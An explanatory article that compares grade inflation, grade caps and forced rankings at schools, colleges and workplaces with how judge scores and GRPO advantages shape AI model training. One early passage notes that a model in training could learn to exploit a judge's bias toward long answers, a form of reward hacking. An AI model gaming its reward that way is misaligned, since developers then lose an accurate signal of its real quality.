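A developer who pays to use a judge through another company's service may not be able to see the probability the judge gives to every score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) notes that when Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge, Google's service returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely options. That is usually enough for a 5-point scale, but it could leave out some scores on a 100-point scale.

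Finer scores also don't correct a judge's standard. If a judge is biased toward long answers, its probabilities will be too, and a model in training could learn to exploit that bias just as it exploits errors in ordinary ratings. Girrbach and colleagues leave reward hacking to future work.

### What lenient grading does to students

For a learner, how hard a grade is to earn can matter more than how well it distinguishes between students. Denning, Nesbit and colleagues studied this in *Easy A's, Less Pay* (2026), using records of high school students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013 and in Maryland from 2013 to 2023. The Maryland records also cover college and earnings.

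To measure leniency, they compared students' grades with their scores on state tests. In simplified form,

grade = a × (this year's test score) + b × (last year's grade) + other controls + L + error

where L is what a particular teacher adds to grades in a given year. The controls include earlier test scores, absences and suspensions. If two teachers have students with similar records and test scores, but one gives Bs where the other gives Cs, the first has a higher L. For leniency at the pass mark, they replaced the grade with whether the student passed, meaning a D or better.

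Students of teachers with a high L did worse the following year. They should have done better if a high L meant that a teacher builds useful skills that the tests miss, such as working in groups. Denning and colleagues estimated each teacher's leniency from other years so that one unusual class would not affect both the leniency measure and the results. They also controlled for how much the teacher usually improves test scores and behavior, because lenient teachers tend to raise test scores less.

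The table shows the effects of one year with math and English teachers whose combined leniency is one standard deviation above average. Each column holds the other kind of leniency constant.

| Outcome | General leniency | Leniency at the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's math score, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No effect |
| Next year's English score, Los Angeles | −0.021 standard deviations | No effect |
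| Graduates within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 percentage points | +0.5 points (uncertain) |
| Graduates within five years, Maryland | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Takes the SAT, both places | −0.5 points | No effect |
| In college a year after high school, Maryland | −0.6 points | No effect |
| Yearly earnings up to six years later, Maryland | −$56 to −$145 | Small gain, clear only in the first three years |

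The harm to each student is small. In math, it is about a fifth as large as the benefit of having teachers who are one standard deviation better at raising test scores. The effect on test scores was much smaller in Maryland than in Los Angeles. But a teacher has many students, and Denning and colleagues estimate that when one teacher is one standard deviation more lenient, that year's roughly 92 students lose a total of $213,872 in lifetime earnings, in present value, or about $2,300 each. The estimate assumes that the percentage loss seen in the first six years lasts for a whole career.

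Students were not assigned to these teachers at random, so lenient teachers may have had students who differed in ways the records don't show. Denning and colleagues found almost no sign of this when they checked students' records from two years earlier. They also cite research by Insler and colleagues at the US Naval Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random. Students of higher-grading instructors there tended to do worse in follow-on courses.

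The likely explanation is that students study less when a given grade takes less work. The records don't include study time, but students of generally lenient teachers were absent more often, which fits this explanation. Stronger and weaker students lost about equally on later tests, whereas stronger students should have lost more if the only problem were that top students relax once they are sure of an A.

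These results are evidence against low standards, not against compression. The average grade in Los Angeles was about a C-plus, and lower in math, so grades were not bunched at the top. Finer grading would not necessarily restore students' effort if each grade remained as easy to earn.

### Leniency at the pass mark

A student who fails a required course, unlike one who gets a C, has to retake it or go without a diploma. Teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient at the pass mark reduced a student's chance of repeating a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 points in Maryland, roughly a tenth of the usual rate in each place. Both this reduction and the gain in graduation were larger among students with below-median grades in eighth grade.

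The longer-term results are mixed. Leniency at the pass mark led more students to enroll in two-year college programs, but fewer to enroll in and finish four-year ones. Denning and colleagues find no clear effect on the total number of students who earned a degree. Earnings rose only briefly, perhaps because a diploma helps people get their first jobs but matters less once employers have seen them work.

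The two kinds of leniency are also hard to separate. In Los Angeles, where students failed about a third of math courses, teachers who graded generously overall also tended to pass more students, with a correlation of .86. Estimates of the separate effects there depend on the teachers who were lenient in one way but not the other. The correlation in Maryland was only about .35, but almost everyone passed, so few students could benefit from a softer pass mark.

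The results suggest that a school can raise its standard for an A without failing more students. A rule that lowered the whole grade distribution would also fail more students, and could keep some weaker students from graduating.

### Effort and tied rewards

At Harvard, students haven't clearly cut back on coursework as As have become more common. In course evaluations that Claybaugh cites, students reported spending 5.55 hours a week on each course outside class in 2015 and 6.30 in 2025. The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analyzed about 130,000 course evaluations and found a further increase between fall 2023 and spring 2026. In a course on sleep, long known as easy, reported work rose from about two hours a week to nearly four. Self-reports are imperfect, and professors were also restricting AI and devices in those years, but the figures don't support the simple claim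 that easy As make students work less.

Compression may have a larger effect on which courses students choose. When most grades are As, a student can hardly stand out by earning another A, but can fall behind with a single A-minus. Claybaugh reports that students feel they have to take courses that seem to guarantee an A, even when others would interest them more or teach them more.

An AI model doesn't withhold effort or choose its tasks during training, so the gradual harm that Denning and colleagues measured has no direct counterpart there. If a judge starts raising every answer's score by the same amount, this does not disturb training until scores reach the top of the scale.

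Ties can do more harm to a model than to a student. A student with the same A as everyone else can still learn from the reading, from comments on an essay or from a friend's better answer. Several common training methods compare the rewards of different answers to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from the comparison if every answer gets the same reward. A model trained this way loses the incentive to improve whenever it loses the information in the scores, while for students these are separate problems. Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of research proposals the same score, would have been of little use as a training judge for that task.

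An inconsistent judge can hide this bunching by breaking ties at random. Suppose four equally good answers each deserve an 8, but one gets a 7. Training would then make that answer less likely, even though it is as good as the others. Over many examples such errors tend to cancel out, but they slow learning and waste computing time. Probability-weighted scores remove this source of noise and can reveal real differences between answers that would otherwise tie, provided the judge's probabilities are informative.

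Ties can form at the bottom of the scale too. If a weak model attempts a hard problem several times and a strict judge fails every attempt, the rewards are all equal. A softer pass mark that accepts partial solutions would let training favor the better attempts. A generous D helps a struggling student differently, by giving them a chance to stay in school. The benefit to the model is temporary, because once it improves enough for nearly every attempt to pass, the rewards tie again at the top.

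## What grade caps and forced rankings did in colleges and workplaces

Some colleges have tried to reverse grade inflation by limiting the grades instructors can give. Wellesley limited the average grade in a course, Princeton set a target for the share of A-range grades in each department, and Harvard has voted to limit the number of As in each course. Some employers are stricter and require managers to sort their staff into performance groups of fixed size. These rules differ in how much flexibility they leave instructors and managers.

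### What each rule fixes

| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Capped average | The highest average a course may have | How the grades spread around the average |
| Capped top grade | The largest share of As | All the grades below an A |
| Full curve | The share of students at every grade | Which student gets which grade |
| Percentile rank | The average rank, which is always one half | The letter grades and the standard behind them |

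Once a course reaches its cap on the average grade, the instructor can raise one student's grade only by lowering others. Suppose the cap is a B+. To raise one student two steps, from B+ to A, the instructor has to lower other grades by a total of two steps, for example by moving two students from B+ to B.

A cap on As doesn't have that drawback, but it can move the bunching down by one grade. In a class of 100 with a limit of 24 As, the instructor can give everyone else an A-minus. Two students picked at random would then have a 64% chance of getting the same grade (0.24² + 0.76²), compared with about half under Harvard's recent grades. The best students would still be easier to find, because only 24 would share the top grade instead of about 67.

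A full curve prevents this by fixing the share of every grade, but then grades no longer refer to a standard. A college can avoid that loss by using percentile rank only for prizes and honors and leaving its letter grades unchanged.

### Wellesley's limit on course averages

In fall 2004, Wellesley, a women's college near Boston, capped the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students at 3.33, a B+. An instructor with an unusually good class could write to the administration to explain a higher average. The college reported each department's grades to the faculty, so colleagues could see who regularly exceeded the limit.

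*The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compares changes between 1998 and 2008 in departments that had to lower their grades under the policy with changes in departments that did not. Economics, mathematics and most of the sciences already had averages below the 3.33 limit, while most of the humanities and the other social sciences had to bring theirs down. The comparison leaves out the year when the faculty debated the policy, because grades had already begun to fall by then.

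The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected departments from the change in the affected ones. Average grades fell by about 0.22 in the affected departments and 0.05 in the others, so the estimated effect is

−0.22 − (−0.05) = −0.17

or about a sixth of a letter grade. Controlling for differences between students, departments and semesters hardly changed this. The estimate assumes that, without the rule, grades in both groups would have moved in parallel. One other reform may make the effect look slightly too small. From spring 2003, students had to decide earlier whether to take a course without a letter grade, which exposed more low grades in the unaffected departments.

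Straight As had made up about 29% of grades in the affected departments, and the rule cut that share by 14 percentage points. Grades in the B range rose by 17 points. Grades of C-minus or below did not increase, and neither did withdrawals. Harvard College's grading subcommittee later criticized limits on averages for encouraging instructors to "buy" As by marking other students down. That incentive exists, but Wellesley's instructors do not seem to have responded to it by giving more very low grades.

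The share of graduates in the affected departments who earned magna cum laude, the second-highest honors, also fell, from about 20% to 16%. The share with the highest honors did not change significantly, probably because those students needed nearly straight As in many departments, including the strict ones.

The rule brought the affected departments' averages close to the 3.33 limit, but from spring 2006 they were slightly above it. These departments still graded more generously than the others, although the gap had halved from about 0.34 to 0.17. Wellesley eventually rolled the policy back. Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026) attributes the reversals at Wellesley and Princeton to concerns about student stress, perceived quotas and other unintended effects.

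### Wider gaps between students

The fall in grades was not the same for all students:

| Group | Effect on grades in affected departments |
|---|---|
| All students | −0.17 |
| Black students | −0.36 |
| Lowest 5% on the SAT verbal test | −0.30 |
| Lowest 5% on the college's quantitative reasoning test | −0.33 |
| Latina students | −0.08 |

The results for low scorers changed little when Butcher and colleagues left Black students out of the sample, so they are partly separate from the results for Black students.

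On one reading, grade compression had hidden existing differences. Suppose two students do work worth 3.6 and 3.2, but a lenient instructor gives both an A-minus, or 3.67. Accurate grading of the same work would lower the first student's grade by 0.07 and the second's by 0.47. The wider gap would then be useful information, because Wellesley tended to direct academic support to courses with large gaps, and the inflated departments had looked as if they needed less support.

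Butcher and colleagues mention in a footnote that the new pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse. Research on stereotype threat suggests that people can do badly when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group. If that happened here, the rule would have created part of the gap.

Grades alone aren't enough to tell which of these readings is right. If Wellesley had kept essays from before and after 2004, outside graders could have marked them together, with names and dates removed. A constant gap in their marks would support the first reading, and a growing gap would support the second.

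Harvard's subcommittee doesn't expect its grade cap to be harder on students from under-resourced high schools, because their current grade averages are not significantly lower than other students'. But if two-thirds of letter grades are As, similar averages are weak evidence of similar performance. Wellesley's data suggest that a gap between the groups may appear only when grades are more spread out.

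### How Wellesley's students responded

Enrollment in the courses subject to the rule fell by about 51 students per department each semester, or 19%, relative to the unaffected departments. The number of majors fell by about eight per department, or 30%. Both percentages are logarithmic estimates, which convert to exact declines of 17% and 26%. Enrollment in advanced courses, which the rule didn't cover, showed no such drop, so a general loss of interest in these subjects probably doesn't explain the declines.

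These are differences between two groups of departments, and they overstate what the affected departments lost. A student who switches from sociology to economics lowers enrollment in one group and raises it in the other, so each switch counts twice.

Most of the change in majors took place within the social sciences, where economics gained and other subjects lost. The humanities' share stayed about the same. The sciences gained a little, though some advocates of stricter grading had hoped it would send more students into science. Students with low test scores were no more likely than others to move.

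Students also rated their instructors lower in the affected departments, by 0.11 on a four-point scale. The share who strongly recommended an instructor fell by 5 percentage points from about 61%, and the share who did not recommend the instructor rose from about 5% to just over 7%. Nearly every student filled in the evaluations, so a change in who responded can't explain the drop. Instructors who feared that strict grading would drive away students and lower their evaluations were therefore right at Wellesley, though most instructors' evaluations fell only modestly.

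The study did not measure whether students learned more. Instructors can meet a limit on course averages by lowering grades, without setting harder work or marking it more carefully.

### Princeton's department targets

Princeton also introduced a grading rule in 2004, but it was looser. The university recommended that each department, over time, give A-range grades for no more than 35% of coursework and 55% of juniors' and seniors' independent work (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*). A department could therefore offset a generous seminar with a stricter lecture course, or a generous year with a stricter one.

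Princeton never reached its target. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A pause in progress toward meeting grade-deflation goal* reports that A-range grades fell from 47% of course grades in 2001–04 and settled at around 40%, while the average grade fell by less than 0.1. In 2010–13, the A-range share was 41.8%.

Even that fall was only partly due to the target. According to Inside Higher Ed, a faculty committee that reviewed the policy in 2014 found that the average grade had risen from 3.03 in 1974 to 3.38 in 2003. But it peaked in the 2002 academic year and fell sharply through 2005, the first year under the target. The committee thought discussing grades had made faculty more careful about them. Some of that discussion was about the coming policy, though, so the effects of the debate and the rule are hard to separate.

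Students disliked the target partly because they thought it was stricter than it was. Clarence Rowley, the engineering professor who chaired the committee, says in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A’s Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* that people often thought it limited As to 35% in each course. Inside Higher Ed also described it that way. The committee concluded that students felt they were competing for scarce As, which added to their stress. The faculty removed the targets on October 6, 2014, and asked each department to set its own standards, according to Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014).

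The committee dropped the target despite finding no evidence that it had hurt graduates in admissions to professional schools or competitions for fellowships. Princeton's students continued to do well in both, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because we don't know how the same students would have done with higher grades.

By 2024–25, two-thirds of Princeton's grades were in the A range, according to The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026). Grades rose at other universities in those years too, but Princeton's share had stayed stable at 40% while its target was in place, which suggests that even a nonbinding limit had held grades down.

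### Cornell's published medians

Instead of capping grades, Cornell's faculty voted in 1996 to publish each course's median grade online and print it on transcripts, so that readers could tell an A in a strict course from an A in a lenient one. In a 2009 study quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Talia Bar, Vrinda Kadiyali and Asaf Zussman found that students used the online medians to find leniently graded courses, though high-ability students did so less than others. Grade inflation accelerated, and the researchers attribute a significant part of the acceleration to students' course choices.

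Average grades can rise in this way even if no instructor becomes more lenient. Suppose one course gives As to 60% of its students and another to 20%. If students divide evenly between the two, 40% of all grades are As. If three-quarters of them choose the first course, the share rises to 50%.

The Harvard College subcommittee expected medians on transcripts to be of little use to employers, because nearly all courses had similar medians, and to give students a convenient list of generous courses. At Harvard in 2025, courses with a median of A accounted for 73% of enrollments, and those with a median in the A range accounted for 95%.

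### Harvard's 20% plus four

In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted 458 to 201 for a limit on As in each course. If n undergraduates take a course for a letter grade, the largest number of As is

0.2n + 4

The extra four As make the limit much looser in small courses. An instructor can give As to all five students in a seminar of five, six in a class of 10, eight in a class of 20, and 24 in a lecture course of 100. The subcommittee estimates that As would make up about 34% of grades overall. There is no limit on A-minuses, because the subcommittee wanted to let instructors recognize any number of students who had mastered the material.

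Instructors can opt out only by grading the whole course as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and such a course doesn't count toward honors. The subcommittee feared that if courses could opt out and still give letter grades, students would collect easy As in them and concentrate their effort on a few capped courses. The faculty also voted 364 to 292 against an amendment that would have let opted-out courses award a "satisfactory-plus".

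Harvard's cap begins in fall 2027, and Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that the college will review it after three years. Its effect may be hard to measure because the share of As had already fallen to 53.4% in fall 2025. According to Fox News, some instructors told the dean that their evaluation scores had gone down. She has since asked faculty to follow the cap a year early, in fall 2026, so comparing grades just before and just after the official start would miss part of its effect. Princeton's experience suggests that some of the earlier decline might have happened without any cap.

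Instructors are also changing what they assess. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026) reports that arts courses are replacing general impressions with more concrete measures of performance, and that some may give up letter grades. Rinard, who voted for the cap, plans a three-hour final and two other written exams for her course on happiness. Such changes may make grades more reliable, but they can also change which students rank highest. For example, students who write well under time pressure may overtake those who are better at long essays.

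### A worked case of percentile rank

The faculty voted separately, 498 to 157, to award honors by average percentile rank. Tied students each get the average of the ranks they occupy, counted from the bottom. In a seminar of ten with six As and four A-minuses, the A students share ranks 5 to 10, which average 7.5, so each has a percentile rank of (7.5 − 1) / 9, or 0.72. The A-minus students share ranks 1 to 4 and get (2.5 − 1) / 9, or 0.17. In a lecture course of 100 with 24 As and 76 A-minuses, the same formula gives 0.88 for an A and 0.38 for an A-minus.

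Now take two students who attend both courses:

| | Lecture course | Seminar | Grade average | Average percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student X | A (0.88) | A-minus (0.17) | 3.835 | 0.53 |
| Student Y | A-minus (0.38) | A (0.72) | 3.835 | 0.55 |

The grade averages are identical, but student Y ranks higher. An A counts for more in the lecture course because it is rarer there, but an A-minus in the seminar lowers a student's standing by more than that advantage. The result depends on how the instructors assign letter grades. If the seminar's instructor also submits numerical scores, the best A-minus student rises from 0.17 to 0.33 and the weakest falls to zero.

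The subcommittee points out that the two reforms have opposite effects on the appeal of small courses. The cap makes them attractive because a larger share of the class can get an A, while the ranking makes them risky because a middling grade can place a student near the bottom. The subcommittee hopes that these incentives will balance and leave students to follow their interests, but they may not be equally strong. A student who cares more about employers than honors will respond mainly to the cap.

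### The dispute over the cap

Supporters see the cap as a solution to the faculty's collective-action problem. Harvard Magazine's *Faculty Set to Vote on Grade Inflation Proposal* reports that Alisha Holland, who co-chaired the subcommittee, told the faculty that junior colleagues had privately expressed relief that they would have cover for the grades they wanted to give. The subcommittee uses the same reasoning to answer the objection that a cap violates academic freedom. It argues that instructors who fear for their enrollments already aren't free to grade as they think right.

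The Times Higher Education opinion article *Harvard’s grade cap won’t restore academic standards* argues that a quota changes the grade statistics without necessarily improving learning. The classicist Richard Thomas, who has taught small classes at Harvard for almost 50 years, expects the cap to damage collaboration in them. Stephanie Burt, an English professor who voted for the cap, agrees that it may discourage group work but thinks its benefits outweigh that harm. In a survey by the undergraduate association, 85% of student respondents opposed the cap.

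Students also worry about competing with graduates of universities that have no cap. Wellesley's students had a similar fear and pointed to online job applications that rejected anyone with a GPA below 3.5. At Harvard, only 3.0% of employers who advertise jobs and 10.5% of those who advertise internships set a minimum GPA. The admissions deans whom the subcommittee consulted said they would take the new rule into account, but no dean had yet had to choose between a Harvard applicant with a B+ and an applicant from elsewhere with an A.

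Other universities may reduce that disadvantage by following Harvard. The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* reported in November 2026 that Yale also has a proposal for a cap. Earlier that year, a Yale committee's report on trust in higher education had suggested a target average of 3.0, a B. That would be much stricter than Harvard's rule, because each A would have to be balanced by something like a C or three B-minuses. An earlier Yale committee proposed a 100-point scale to allow finer distinctions, when 62% of grades were As or A-minuses, but then abandoned the idea, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Committee rethinks solution to grade "compression"*.

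### Unusually strong and unusually small groups

A limit on the share of high grades assumes that every group contains about the same share of excellent work. The Harvard Crimson editorial *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) objects that courses can share a grading standard without having the same distribution of grades. Its examples include Mathematics 55 and Physics 16, advanced courses whose students arrive well prepared.

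Suppose two classes of 20 students take the same exam, and a score of 90 or more is A-level work. Fourteen students in the strong class score at least 90, and three in the ordinary class do. Harvard's formula allows eight As in each class.

| | Strong class | Ordinary class |
|---|---|---|
| Students who score 90 or more | 14 | 3 |
| As allowed | 8 | 8 |
| A-level students who can't get an A | 6 | 0 |
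| Students below the standard who could get an A | 0 | 5 |
| Percentile rank of a student who scores 92 | 0.53 (10th of 20) | 0.95 (2nd of 20) |

The cap forces the instructor of the strong class to misgrade six students. It only allows the five extra As in the ordinary class, whereas a full curve with 40% As would require them and so misgrade students in both classes. Percentile rank also differs greatly between the two classes for the same score of 92, so choosing the stronger class can hurt a student's chances of earning honors.

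Small groups have a similar problem even when nobody selects the students. Suppose each student independently has a 20% chance of doing A-level work. A class of ten will contain exactly two such students only 30% of the time. If the instructor has to give exactly two As, about one student in ten will get the wrong grade on average. In a class of 100 with 20 As, only about three students in a hundred will, because chance variation is proportionally smaller in a larger class.

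Harvard's four extra As protect small classes that happen to have more excellent students than usual. A class of ten may give six As, and if each student has a 20% chance of doing A-level work, more than six will do so in fewer than one in a thousand classes. But in a selective seminar of the same size where each student has an 80% chance, more than six will do so 88% of the time. The extra As are therefore too few for many excellent small classes, and they make almost no difference in a large course full of excellent students.

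Each college has had some way of making exceptions. Wellesley's instructors could write a letter, and Princeton's departments could balance one course against another. Harvard's subcommittee proposed letting two courses on similar material transfer As between them, so that students wouldn't lose out by choosing the harder one. If the strong and ordinary classes in the example shared their 16 As, the strong class could have 13 and the ordinary class three, leaving only one student with the wrong grade. The exam shows how to divide the As in this example because both classes took it, but few courses share an exam, and every instructor has a reason to claim that this year's students are exceptional.

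A quota on AI answers would have the same flaw if it applied to each model separately. A rule that accepted only the best fifth of each model's answers would reject good answers from a strong model and accept bad ones from a weak model.

### Forced ranking and sabotage

*Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends* (Yu, 2026) describes some students' fears that the cap will make classmates hostile, leading them to feed each other wrong answers or talk at length in seminars to use up the time. Yu, a chemistry student, thinks students will still collaborate because many problem sets are too hard to do alone. At Princeton, complaints were mainly about stress and a sense of competition. The Wellesley study did not measure cooperation, so the best evidence on sabotage comes from workplace research.

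Many companies have used forced distributions, which require managers to place set shares of employees in each performance category. The aim is to stop managers from rating nearly everyone as good. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (2013). Participants did a real task for bonuses that depended on their supervisors' ratings. Some supervisors could give any ratings they liked, while others had to differentiate between their workers.

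Productivity was about 6 to 12% higher with the forced distribution, probably because working harder earns little extra when a lenient supervisor gives almost everyone a high rating. The benefit was less clear among participants who had already worked under unrestricted ratings. When workers had a simple way to sabotage each other, the forced distribution became harmful.

The incentive is easy to see with two workers. If the bonus depends on who produces more, what matters is the difference

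own output − rival's output

When a bonus goes to the worker who produces more than a rival, reducing the rival's output by one unit helps as much as producing one more unit, and may take less effort. Workers gain nothing from sabotage if the bonus instead depends on reaching a stated standard.

Group size changes the strength of this incentive. In a course of 100 students with 24 As, harming one classmate will rarely move the saboteur above the cutoff. In a seminar of five under Harvard's cap, everyone can have an A, so there is no cutoff to compete for. But the percentile ranking for honors brings competition back into the small seminars that the extra four As were meant to protect. Overtaking one classmate raises a student's percentile rank by 1 / (n − 1), which is about a hundredth in a class of 100 and a quarter in a class of five.

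Experiments with a few strangers and small bonuses suggest that the same ranking rule may help where people work alone and do damage where they depend on each other. They can't predict how students will treat people they live with for four years. AI answers written independently resemble the work of people working alone, since one answer can't make another worse.

### Diminishing returns from dismissing the lowest-ranked

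Some companies went further and dismissed their lowest-ranked employees. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated this practice in *Forced Distribution Rating Systems and the Improvement of Workforce Potential* (2005). In their model, companies repeatedly replaced their lowest-rated workers. The average potential of the workforce improved noticeably, but most of the gain came in the first several years.

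A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and the company measures it perfectly. Each year, the company dismisses the bottom tenth and hires replacements who are, on average, as good as the original workforce.

| Year | Gain in average ability (standard deviations) | Cutoff, as a percentile of the original workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 10th |
| 2 | 0.11 | 18th |
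| 5 | 0.07 | 36th |
| 10 | 0.04 | 53rd |

The weakest people leave first, so each round removes better workers than the one before. By the tenth year, the company dismisses some people who would have been slightly above average when it began, and replaces them with recruits who are no better on average.

Errors in the ratings make the gains smaller. If ratings correlate at 0.5 with ability, the first-year gain halves to 0.09. The calculation leaves out hiring and training costs and any loss of cooperation among the people who stay. A college that caps As doesn't get the early gain, since it keeps the same students and changes only their grades.

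## Grading on a curve inside model training

Some of the most common training methods already grade on a curve by scoring several answers to the same prompt and training the model on how each compares with the rest. Developers adopted these methods mainly to save computing power, but the methods also show how grading on a curve affects the training signal.

### How GRPO works

The best-known method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict the reward of a typical answer to each prompt, and then reinforced answers that beat the prediction. GRPO does without the second model. The language model answers each prompt several times, often 8 or 16, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. Each answer then gets an advantage

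A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

where r_i is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage has a larger effect.

| Rewards of four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.175 | 0.043 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
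| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.043 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.043 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A harsh judge might give four answers 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and a generous judge might give the same answers 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Both sets of scores produce the same advantages, so a uniform shift in severity has no effect on training. Three correct answers and one wrong one would also produce these advantages, even though a gap of 0.1 may mean very little. When all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

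GRPO's curve fixes the average advantage at zero and the spread at one, but unlike a quota, it doesn't fix how many answers end up above average. In the table, three of the four answers are above average in some groups, and only one is in another.

An answer with a reward of 0.2 gets the largest boost in the table because the other three got 0.1. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO can therefore reinforce failed answers. This can happen only when failed answers in a group get different rewards, as they can when a judge gives partial credit but not when a program marks answers right or wrong. It is especially likely early in training or on hard tasks, where most attempts fail and the least bad one scores above the group's average. Training could prevent this by never comparing an answer with anything lower than a pass mark, but the pass mark would have to represent the same quality of answer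 even as the judge changes.

### When tiny gaps count as large ones

Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies all differences between scores, including those caused by errors. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of noise, halving the variance of a prompt's rewards doubles the lower limit on the mean squared error of the training update. A judge's occasional error therefore distorts training most when the other scores are nearly equal.

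Small bonuses can have the same effect. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a task and up to 0.01 for correctly predicting what it will observe next. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73. If all four fail and only one earns the 0.01 bonus, that attempt also gets about +1.73. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyzes this problem in agents rewarded for their predictions and reports that these rewards made GRPO training collapse.

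*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) found a similar problem in training a model to make recommendations, where the reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. After the division, an item that one person in 40 had named could count as much as one that all 40 had named. In one run that did not control the length of the model's lists, the model moved very far from its starting point after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally on the same kind of reward with length control, so the amplification is a risk but does not always make training fail.

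### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for removing the division by the standard deviation. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is small if the model gets nearly every attempt at a question right or nearly every attempt wrong. Dividing by it therefore gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

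Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how strongly a group pushes the model toward its correct answers and away from its wrong ones. If k of G answers are correct, the strength under GRPO is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

which is the standard deviation itself. Without the division, the strength is σ².

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Strength with division | Strength without division |
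|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In GRPO, an evenly split group of eight answers has the strongest overall effect on training. Its effect is about 1.5 times that of a group with one correct answer, compared with about 2.3 times without dividing by the group's standard deviation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as loudest about prompts that are almost decided. This is true only of the one answer that differs from the other seven, which has an advantage of 2.65 if it is correct and -2.65 if it is wrong.

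Liu, Chen and colleagues call their version Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It drops the division by the standard deviation and also a division by the length of the answer, which had penalized each word of a long wrong answer less than each word of a short one. In their tests on mathematics, models trained with Dr. GRPO reasoned about as well as those trained with GRPO, and their wrong answers were much shorter. The wrong answers probably got shorter because of the change to the length division. The experiment made both changes together, so it can't isolate the effect of dropping the standard deviation.

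Extra weight on hard questions can be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts whose difficulty followed that of real mathematics problems. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation treated each prompt as independent and used no language model, so a real model might behave differently. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Dr. GRPO by further increasing the advantage of rare correct answers to hard questions.

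The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when the size of a reward carries information. In *AlphaBet* (2026), a model learned to forecast events by stating probabilities. Its rewards came from scoring rules under which the best strategy is to state the true probability. The division made the probabilities too extreme, though the model picked the most likely outcome about as often as before.

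A small example shows why. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model gives forecasts of 65% and 75%. The Brier rule subtracts the squared error, so the rewards are:

| | Forecast of 65% | Forecast of 75% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens (70% of the time) | −0.1225 | −0.0625 | 0.06 in favor of 75% |
| It does not happen (30%) | −0.4225 | −0.5625 | 0.14 in favor of 65% |

On average the two forecasts do equally well, because the higher one loses by more but less often (0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14). With a group of two, GRPO turns both gaps into advantages of +1 and −1, so the higher forecast wins 70% of the time by the same margin as it loses 30% of the time. Training therefore keeps pushing the forecasts upward.

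*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also found that removing the division improved how accurately a model expressed its uncertainty, by an average of 0.06 on the paper's measure. For scores from a judge, the choice to keep or remove the division depends on whether a large gap between two scores reliably means a large difference in quality.

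### Groups with equal rewards

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that all G answers get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that eight answers are all right or all wrong is less than 1%. If it has a 90% chance of solving the problem, that figure is 43%. Bay and Yearick applied this calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems, using the recorded success rates of a small Llama model. About 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight answers, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64.

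When all the answers in a group get the same reward, GRPO learns nothing from those rewards, whether the answers are equally good or equally bad. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper attributes this to groups with equal rewards, which contribute nothing "even if every response is unsafe", though it did not count how many groups were affected. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the model can still change a little in such cases if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original model.

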